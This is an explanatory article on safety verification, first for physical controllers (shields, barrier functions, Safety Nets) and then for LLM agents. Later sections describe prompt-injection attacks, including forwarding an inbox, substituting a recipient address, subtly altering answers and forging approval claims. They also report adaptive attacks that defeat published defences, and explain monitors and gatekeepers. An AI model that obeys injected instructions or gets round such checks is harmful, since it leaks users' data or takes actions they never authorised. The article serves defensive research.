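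To build the shield, a program treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses whether the valve is open, and the environment chooses any flows within the stated limits. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The program finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever flows the environment chooses. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of these states.

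The resulting shield doesn't let the learner open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody is using water. From 93 litres, the level would reach 99, but from 94 it would reach 100, which the specification forbids.

A designer can place the shield before the learner, so that the learner chooses from a list of safe actions, or after it, so that the shield replaces unsafe choices. A learner in the second arrangement may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

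Building the shield requires only a coarse model of the environment, and the computation does not grow with the size of the learner's network. But the model must include everything the environment can do. If a fault in the water supply raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. The construction counts any behavior outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield offers no protection against it.

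### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves the network alone until the last safe moment and then switches to the backup, which for a car may mean an emergency stop. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive throughout the safe set and negative outside it. The controller may take an action only if

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

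where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition requires that h not decrease, and the machine cannot leave. Further inside, h may fall, but only at a limited rate. At each moment, a program picks the permitted action closest to the one the network proposed.

For the braking car, ignoring the delay, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/10. Let α(h) be 0.5h, so that h can lose at most half its value per second. If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt is −v(1 + u/5). At 20 m/s, the condition becomes u ≤ h/8 − 5, which gives these limits:

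| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex monitor for the same car would do nothing until 40 m and then brake fully. The barrier function starts to limit the network earlier. A steeper α would delay this but make the correction more abrupt.

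The guarantee also requires that an action satisfying the condition always be available. For this car, full braking satisfies it everywhere in the safe set. On ice, the condition could still require braking of 5 m/s² near the edge, which the tyres could not provide. A *robust* barrier function accounts for such uncertainty by requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated limit. As with the braking distance, a wider limit keeps the car further from the obstacle. Finding a suitable h is the hard part, and for machines with many moving parts the known methods often give a much smaller safe set than is possible.

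### Storing a network's mistakes in a table

The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance were built because the original decision table is too large. Even a reduced version of the horizontal table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and one recent flight computer has 512 MB. A network compresses the table but gets some entries wrong. A *Safety Net* keeps the network and adds a small lookup table for the cases where the network is wrong or hasn't been proved correct.

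*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes the original design from 2021. Its developers divided the possible inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier bounded the network's output and tried to prove that all the advice it could give there was consistent with the original table. If the proof failed, the developers stored the box's correct entries in a lookup table, even though the network might have been right. In flight, the system searches the lookup table first and uses the network only if the input is not in a stored box. About 95% of the network's answers agreed with the original table. The networks took up 122 to 218 MB, and the lookup tables less than 0.2 MB.

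Christensen and colleagues used much smaller networks and tested them at every point on a grid instead of proving anything about boxes. They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems: HCAS, which advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, which advises them to climb or descend.

| System | Grid points | Network correct | Networks | Lookup table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
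| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The network's design affects the size of the lookup table, but not whether the combined system gives the right answer on the grid. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. More layers made the table larger again, and more units mostly made the results less consistent between training runs. Small networks needed a table at least ten times smaller when they learned only which advice was best rather than the score of every option. Training and testing on the same data, usually a mistake, was appropriate here because the network only has to memorise a known table.

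The paper compares these totals with the 4 GiB table, but that table covers many more situations. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft. On a regular grid, an entry's position identifies it, so a plain table can store the best advice in one byte per point. This takes about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets use. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. The method may be more useful for the full ACAS Xu system, which would have about 1.2 billion states in each part, but they haven't tested it at that scale.

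Their guarantee is also narrower than the one from 2021, because it comes from testing individual grid points rather than from a proof that covers every input in a box. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, so an aircraft between two points gets advice meant for a slightly different situation. Both versions guarantee agreement with the original table, but not that following the table prevents collisions.

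### Proving safety before the machine runs

If engineers can describe a whole system in equations, including its controller, they may be able to prove it safe without a runtime check. One way is to find a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the system's state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- Wherever B is zero, the system's motion makes B decrease.

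The system could reach an unsafe state only if B rose from zero or below to a positive value, which the third condition prevents. The sign convention is the opposite of the one used for h above.

A neural network can serve as B without making the argument circular, because anyone can check the three conditions. Earlier tools trained a candidate on sample states, searched for a state that violated a condition, and repeated the process. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combined training and search in a form of certified training, which bounds B over whole regions of states and measures how far those bounds violate the conditions. If this measure reaches zero, the certificate is valid and training can stop.

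The method succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 13 systems with two to nine state variables. On one eight-variable system it took an average of 1.0 seconds, while an earlier tool, FOSSIL, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten attempts. On a second system, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. Success depended on choosing a suitable network for B, and the simplest network tested never worked on the second system.

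Another approach is to prove a property of the controller's network and then use it in a proof about the whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) does this for a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The device's network calculates each dose from the patient's current drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification is that the drug level never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

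They first found a condition on a single dose. The drug level just before the dose, plus the highest level the new dose would cause alone, must not exceed the limit. If the limit is 40 units and the patient is at 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak. An automatic verifier proved that the network always meets this condition for patients within certain ranges, such as a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C.

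The second proof, about 1,200 lines long, shows that the condition is enough. Doses must be far enough apart for each to peak before the next. The amount left from earlier doses is already falling when a new one arrives, so the total cannot exceed the old level plus the new peak, and the same reasoning applies to every later dose. Rocq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, confirmed this argument. The proof holds for any length of time, while automatic tools that analyse the network and its surroundings together rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps.

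The guarantee depends on a simple model that treats the body as a single volume of blood, and the network was trained on simulated patients. Rocq accepts the verifier's result without rechecking it, so an error in the verifier could invalidate the guarantee. The specification only rules out overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it.

The second proof holds for any controller that meets the dose condition, so engineers could use an unverified network and have a small program reduce any dose that breaks the condition. This would protect against overdoses equally well, but a network verified in advance needs no corrections during treatment.

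### Why few language-model tasks qualify

All the runtime methods need a measurable state, a backup that is always available, and a precise specification. For the car, the state is its distance and speed, the backup is its brakes, and the specification is a rule against hitting things. Most tasks given to language models lack at least one of these three.

Measuring the state is often the biggest obstacle. Whether an email does harm may depend on what its readers already know and intend to do, which no sensor can measure. A second language model could estimate the risk, but the safety guarantee would then depend on that model's unverified judgement. The check also has to predict what an action will lead to. Fairly simple physical equations can predict a car's motion, but there are no comparable equations for events in an office. For this reason, some researchers hope to build gatekeepers with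 much broader world models.

The email agent can always send nothing as a backup, but doing nothing is safe only if the agent's earlier actions have left things in a safe state. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in neither place, and it cannot recall a message it has already sent. Silence can also be harmful, for instance if someone has asked which symptoms of an overdose need an ambulance.

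Nobody has formally specified what makes advice misleading. Designers can substitute something measurable, such as a list of forbidden words, but proving that a system avoids those words does little to show whether its advice misleads anyone.

Some narrow tasks meet all three needs. Suppose an agent pays invoices and must not spend more than $5,000 a day. The state is the day's running total, the specification is a single inequality, and the backup is to hold a payment until a person approves it. The check must handle payments one at a time, because two simultaneous requests for $3,000 could otherwise both pass. With that precaution, the limit holds whatever the model proposes. The agent could still pay a forged invoice for $4,900, because the running total doesn't show whether an invoice is genuine.

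## Agent architectures that hold when the model is deceived

A spending limit enforced by ordinary software still holds after someone deceives the language model it constrains. Any agent that reads outside material, such as emails or web pages, is exposed to *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in that material which the agent may obey as if its user had given it. For example, someone could send an email agent a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Developers can try to make the model ignore such instructions, or they can assume that it will sometimes obey and limit what the agent can do.

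### Defences that rely on the model

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences of the first kind. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested their defences against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

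Spotlighting, one of the 12 defenses, marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell instructions from untrusted text. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks got past it, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks did. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters that screen text for injections, still failed 71% of the time. In a red-teaming competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every case on a subset of the tests, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

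The tests differed, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences. They show that a good score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works. Filters may still be worth using because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

A low attack success rate gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so later attempts were less likely to succeed than the first.

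Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and careless programs pasted them into database queries. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each query before adding the user's input, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this works because database languages have a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so they conclude that software outside the model has to separate the two.

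### How CaMeL handles one request

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the *dual-model pattern*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never receives that text and refers to the quarantined model's results only by name, for example when it sends the software a command to display "summary 1".

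CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this pattern. Its designers described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through their main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

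1. The privileged model sees only the user's words. From these it writes a short program, in a restricted form of the language Python, that finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the notes. The privileged model doesn't see them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. The program can require a particular format, such as a valid email address.
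4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that looks at the tool, the values it would receive and their labels. The policy then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the attacker adds an instruction to email every file to a stranger. The instruction may deceive the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program contains no step that emails every file.

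The attacker could instead get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The dual-model pattern alone would then send the document to the attacker. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the CaMeL paper, identifies this flaw in Willison's proposal. CaMeL's policy can block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source, or require the user's approval first. The attacker might also change the document's name, so that Bob receives the wrong file. The policy can block this only if the labels show that Bob isn't allowed to read that file.

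The trusted base includes the interpreter, the labels, the policies and the user's own words. Security doesn't depend on either model recognising an injection, so the attacks that defeated the 12 defences don't automatically work here.

CaMeL checks calls one at a time, as they happen, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every support ticket it opens. A plan can also run for a long time before the policy blocks its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before anything runs. It turns the program into a diagram of possible states, then uses a tool called a *model checker* to search the diagram exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule.

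In one example, an agent that responds to cyberattacks may not disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If the plan contains a path that skips approval, the model checker finds it, and the privileged model can try to repair the plan. The checker assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times. This over-approximation may block safe plans, but it doesn't hide violations that occur only after many repetitions.

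### Labels, permissions and narrower agents

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also uses labels for *information-flow control*, which means tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go. It labels messages and tool results by how trustworthy and how confidential they are, combines the labels as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call. It can also hide selected information from the planning model, so that an untrusted document doesn't have to taint every later decision.

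Progent, another 2025 system, controls permissions instead of tracking data. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against it. According to *CapLite* (2026), in tests the model writes the policy, the code always allows certain reading tools, and the model updates the policy after every successful call. The updates make Progent more flexible than a fixed plan, but they also let the model change what the agent may do, and an attacker might deceive that model.

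Progent is easier to adopt than CaMeL because developers can place it between an existing agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires them to rebuild the agent. However, Progent doesn't track where a tool call's arguments came from. If its policy permits payments to any supplier, it allows a payment whether the user or a forged email named the supplier.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a catalogue by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. Their patterns all make an agent safer by preventing it from solving arbitrary tasks. Besides the dual-model pattern, the catalogue covers *plan-then-execute* agents, which fix their tool calls before they read anything untrusted. All these designs apply least privilege and complete mediation to an agent's tools, but they limit a deceived model in different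 ways:

| Design | What limits a deceived model | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | The model that reads untrusted text has no tools | Supply a false address that the agent then uses |
| CaMeL | A program fixed in advance, and policies that check labels | Supply false values that the policies accept |
| FIDES | Labels for trust and confidentiality | Reveal data through choices that the labels don't record |
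| Progent | A list of permitted calls for each request | Misuse a permitted call |

### Tasks solved, attacks stopped and cost

Most evaluations use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated settings like banking and office work, and 629 test cases that combine a task with an attack. Narisetty and colleagues collected the designers' own results. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports only a modest loss of usefulness for FIDES.

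These tests used attacks written before the designs existed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to each one. On GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones got past it. Nasr and colleagues reported a 71% attack success rate against the same filter, which shows that AutoDojo's rates are lower bounds too. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt worked and has six rounds to improve.

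Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%. DRIFT restricts an agent to a plan, but it also uses a language model to check whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Ma and colleagues found that adapting the attacks generally raised success rates more against designs that rely on a model at runtime for such checks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, though a single-digit percentage of the fixed attacks still succeeded against it. The zero originally reported for CaMeL covered only attacks within its threat model, which may explain the difference.

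On four of the five models, CaMeL also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, describes the loss as comparatively modest. The choice of model probably explains part of this disagreement, since CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters and prompt-based defences in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

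Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open, and found that attacks also succeeded more often on the more open tasks. Without a defence, the fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases where the user specified everything, such as a change to a given address. The rate was 63.9% where the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount on a bill, and 87.5% where the user let outside content determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list at this web address".

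Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% in all three groups. They did so on many of the open-ended tasks by allowing only read-only tools, which also prevents the agent from doing what is on the list. A benchmark with few open-ended tasks will overstate how useful a restrictive design is.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, AgentPI, to correct this. Its tasks require the agent to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file or taking one of two actions depending on a result. None of the eight defences tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Those that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

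### What an attacker can still achieve

None of these designs ensures that the agent's answer is true. If a user asks for a summary of a document that an attacker has altered, the quarantined model may return a false summary without calling any tool. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem.

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such errors. In its example, a user wants a public announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and an injection gets the assistant to write 11 a.m. Nearly everything in the announcement is right, so the user may not notice. The attacker had three attempts at each task. Against Meta SecAlign, at least one attempt succeeded on 3.2% of tasks when the injections asked for something unrelated to the task, but on 36.7% when they asked for an incorrect version of the right answer. The models were tested without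 CaMeL or a similar design around them, but labels and tool permissions wouldn't correct the starting time.

A second gap concerns decisions that should depend on untrusted content. For example, a user may want the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. CaMeL can handle this if the program contains the condition and the policy allows the result, but the sender still controls whether the meeting appears and what the entry says. If the user can't describe the possible actions in advance, a fixed program can't handle the task.

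The policies may also be wrong. In CaMeL, people have to write and update them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he already finds Amazon's cloud permission settings hard. A language model writes Progent's policies, which saves work, but they may grant too much or too little access.

Labels depend on someone marking the sources correctly. All the designs treat the user's own words as trusted, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into a request gives it the highest trust. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, because one forgotten label can let an attack through unnoticed.

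When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user to approve it. People who see such requests all day may approve them without reading them, which makes the approval step useless. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Each additional approval step adds to users' fatigue, so a policy that requires approval for everything may be less safe in practice than one that requires it only for unusual recipients or large payments.

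### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Even for designs that control an agent's actions, a proof still needs a definition of success. Noninterference, which forbids any influence, is too strong because it would stop the email agent from replying to messages. It would also stop an assistant from telling anyone when its user is free, if the rule were that the user's private data can't influence the messages outsiders receive. Designers can list exceptions, but they need a new list for each task.

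*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a *reference agent* that has the same plan and the same monitor, the software that allows or refuses each tool call, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. An agent is *relatively secure* if an injection doesn't let the attacker tell apart any secrets that the reference agent would have kept indistinguishable.

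Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. The agent leaks the difference between them if some attacker input makes it behave visibly differently with s₁ than with s₂. Relative security requires that the reference agent also leak every difference the agent leaks, though possibly in response to a different input.

Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email tells the assistant to send the calendar, and it obeys. Relative security permits this, because the attacker could have gotten the calendar by asking for a meeting. If an injection instead makes the assistant send a password reset code, the design fails, because no ordinary email would have made the reference agent reveal the code.

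This definition can be too permissive. Suppose the agent's job is to let each correspondent guess a four-digit code once and to say whether the guess was right. A correspondent can tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the whole code therefore counts as relatively secure, although an honest guess would usually rule out only one of 10,000 possibilities. Dongol also defines a stricter version, which fixes the reference agent's input before anyone knows the secret. The injection does not count as relatively secure under that version.

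The main theorem concerns a *fence*, a rule that takes away an agent's tools once it has read untrusted content. Every plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads such content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each obeyed instruction makes only one tool call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees only the content and order of messages, not their timing.

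Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents. They are simplified models of design ideas, not complete versions of CaMeL or any other system, and some of the proofs cover only the particular attack in the example. The verdicts show how much depends on details:

| Design | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw web access when the agent reads an email | Proved | The monitor refuses the injected web request |
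| Withdraw the sending tool after the agent has read the email | Refuted | The model can obey before the tool is gone |
| Allow one message, sent before the agent reads the email | Proved | The injection has no messages left to use |
| Allow one message, sent after the agent reads the email | Refuted | The injected message can go out first |
| User approves the next use of the sending tool | Refuted | An injected message can use up the approval |
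| User approves the exact message | Proved if timing is hidden | Only the approved words can go out |
| Spotlighting | Refuted unless the model respects the marks | The definition lets the attacker choose how the model reads them |
| Two models without labels | Refuted | The quarantined model can put private notes in its answer |
| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | Proved if refusals are hidden | The monitor blocks every message that contains private data |

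The last design also blocks honest replies that contain private data. This isn't a fault under relative security, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't send those replies either. A monitor that blocks every reply would also meet this standard, so designers have to test usefulness separately.

Labels can also miss information that a program reveals through its choices. For example, a program might send "1" if the quarantined model answers yes and "0" if it answers no. Neither digit is private, so the monitor allows both. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's notes, the digit reveals something about those notes. Dongol refuted this design too. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet analysed that mode.

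Removing a permission can make a relatively secure agent insecure. Suppose an agent plans to email a report to an outsider, and an injection makes it leak the same report to that outsider through a web request. The outsider learns nothing extra from the injection. If the designer then blocks email but leaves web requests allowed, the reference agent no longer reveals the report, but the deceived agent still does.

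Claude Code generated the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines, and the proof checker Isabelle verified every step. A proof checker can't confirm that the definitions match a real agent, and several of the assumptions are easy to break. For instance, displaying a reply to the user must not load an image from the attacker's server, because that would send the attacker a signal. A calendar also doesn't count as a trusted source if it accepts invitations from strangers.

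The framework covers only leaks, so it does not address an injection that makes the agent delete files without revealing anything. It also does not cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes. Many agents work this way because it lets them respond to what they find.

### Whether agents will always fall for injections

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data misses much of the problem. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent has to decide whether that claim is true, and checking the email for instructions won't settle it. A design that ignores all such claims will turn down genuine refund requests.

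An agent cannot reliably pay real requests and refuse false ones if it can't tell them apart. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can, but the approval is real in one and invented by an attacker in the other. The agent must pay with the same probability q in both. It therefore falls for the false request with probability q and refuses the real one with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays only 10% of the time when the request is false must also refuse 90% of the time when it is real.

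The proof doesn't show that there are always such pairs of situations that look the same to the agent. If the agent can look up approvals in a system the attacker can't alter, it can tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, but they expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently. The theorem covers only what an agent can do with the evidence it has, so the paper's title is a prediction about future agents.

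Their experiments show how badly models can judge such claims. In one, users asked an email assistant based on a Llama model only for a summary, but it sent an unauthorised reply in about half the cases. A version of the model trained to resist injections sent one in more than 85%. In another experiment, adaptive attacks on an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, although fewer than 1% of the original emails had worked.

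These results are less damaging to CaMeL and Progent than they look. In the second experiment, too, the user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. A program or policy based only on the user's request would not have permitted sending email, so a deceived model could not have sent any. The harder case is a user who says "deal with my legal correspondence", because almost any reply might be legitimate.

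Stating explicit boundaries helped even without such a design. In 100 scenarios, the assistant received a message containing a permitted request and a request to write to an outsider, which its user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 scenarios. After the user said that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. A monitor that checks the recipient's address could enforce the same rule on all three models.

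"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, claims strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft but says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is compatible with both statements. With the right policy, CaMeL can ensure that the refund email never authorises a payment by itself. Somebody then has to verify the approval, or the agent will refuse real refunds as well as false ones.

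Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in defences outside the model rests mostly on tests against fixed attacks, as it did for the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated. They therefore tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack tailored to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

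That is encouraging but weak evidence. They tried one hand-written adaptive attack, which may have failed because it was also less persuasive to the agent. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attack worked even without Progent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller loss for Progent in tests without attacks, at most 7 percentage points, so the small model used here, which also had to write the policies, may explain part of the larger loss.

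Narisetty and colleagues next want to try an attack that uses only actions the policy permits. Some attacks of this kind need no experiment to demonstrate, such as the forged invoice that stays under the spending limit. Stopping that invoice requires a trustworthy record of what the company ordered.

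## Proofs about the whole system and its environment

A record of what the company ordered is a small model of the world outside the agent. Ordinary software could use it to check that an invoice matches a real purchase, which a spending limit cannot do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this idea to systems as complicated as power grids, DNA synthesis and the climate. They call the approach *guaranteed safe AI*.

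In this approach, the AI system proposes an output, such as an hour-by-hour schedule for a power grid, instead of acting on the world directly. A *gatekeeper* releases the output only if a verifier shows that it meets a safety specification according to a world model. The runtime check on a car's brakes works much the same way, except that its world model is a single formula about speed and distance.

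Nobody has to understand the AI system, because the verifier examines only the system's proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues think checking these proposals may be easier than understanding the system. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They add that only experience can show which other fields are like chess in this respect.

### Three parts, from weak to strong

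Their definition sets three conditions:

- The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that provably approaches the right answer as the computation continues.
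- The world model must cover every possible future effect that matters to the specification, and should over-approximate those effects where feasible.

Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them on separate scales. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Scale | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics (4) |
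| Specification | 0–7 | The intuitions of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for a few properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier | 0–10 | Improvised tests (1) | Automated red-teaming (4) | A proven limit on the probability of failure (9) |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier may not have finished working through the possible cases, but how much remains is known. Designers can mix levels of world model within one system, for instance by modelling sensors precisely and people loosely. At the top level, the system needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The email agent's guarantee comes fairly close to that level, since it holds whatever the incoming messages contain.

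Many developers already train simulators that they call world models, but these are at the weak end of the scale. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such models learn to predict what usually happens, and rarely come with explicit assumptions or limits on their uncertainty. They may also learn correlations where a safety argument needs causes. People slow down in fog, for example, so crash records can make fog look less dangerous than it would be for a car that kept its speed.

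### One gatekeeper decision

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for switching power lines during repairs, and the specification limits the chance of cutting off a hospital to 1 in a million. The engineers have three models of the grid and aren't sure which is right. The verifier calculates the chance of cutting off a hospital under each model.

| Model | Weight the engineers give it | Chance of harm, per million |
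|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 |

If the gatekeeper averages over the models, the chance of harm per million is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.66,

and the plan passes. If the plan has to be safe under every model, the gatekeeper blocks it, because model C puts the chance at 3 in a million.

Averaging uses everything the engineers believe, but it makes the decision depend on the weights. If A and B keep their two-to-one ratio, the plan passes as long as C's weight is below about 23%. An engineer who gives C a weight of 10% and one who gives it 25% will reach opposite decisions, and there may be little evidence about which of them is right. Approving many plans doesn't average out the error either, because if model C is correct, it is correct for every plan. In that case, a gatekeeper that approves a million plans like this one will cut off three hospitals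 on average.

Guarding against every model makes the weights irrelevant, but the decision then depends on which models are included. A single far-fetched model in which all switching is dangerous would block every switching plan.

The gatekeeper can also work with a range of weights. If the engineers are confident only that C's weight is between 5% and 20%, the average is between 0.53 and 0.92 in a million, and the plan passes. If the weight could be as high as 30%, the average could reach 1.18 in a million, and the gatekeeper blocks the plan.

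People can express *Bayesian* uncertainty as a probability, but they have no good basis for expressing *Knightian* uncertainty that way. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI allows for both, because the world model may return a set of probability distributions for each action. The definition doesn't specify how cautious to be about that set, so somebody has to choose the level of caution as well as the limit.

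### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson objects that any such proof applies to a simplified description of the world, not the world itself. He cites, among other examples, the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely or that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. Dickson also argues that a proof about a physical system would need detailed measurements of its starting state, which are often impossible to get.

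Nora Ammann, who contributed to the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model needs to be correct rather than exact. If the model correctly predicts that a component will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on that limit without knowing the temperature at each moment. They also don't need a complete measurement of the starting state, as long as the model over-approximates the possible states.

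This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to show that the model leaves nothing out. Ammann cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to simulate, but adding three springs to the model made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that this simulation had no certified limit on its error. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can be accurate enough to be useful, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove them sound.

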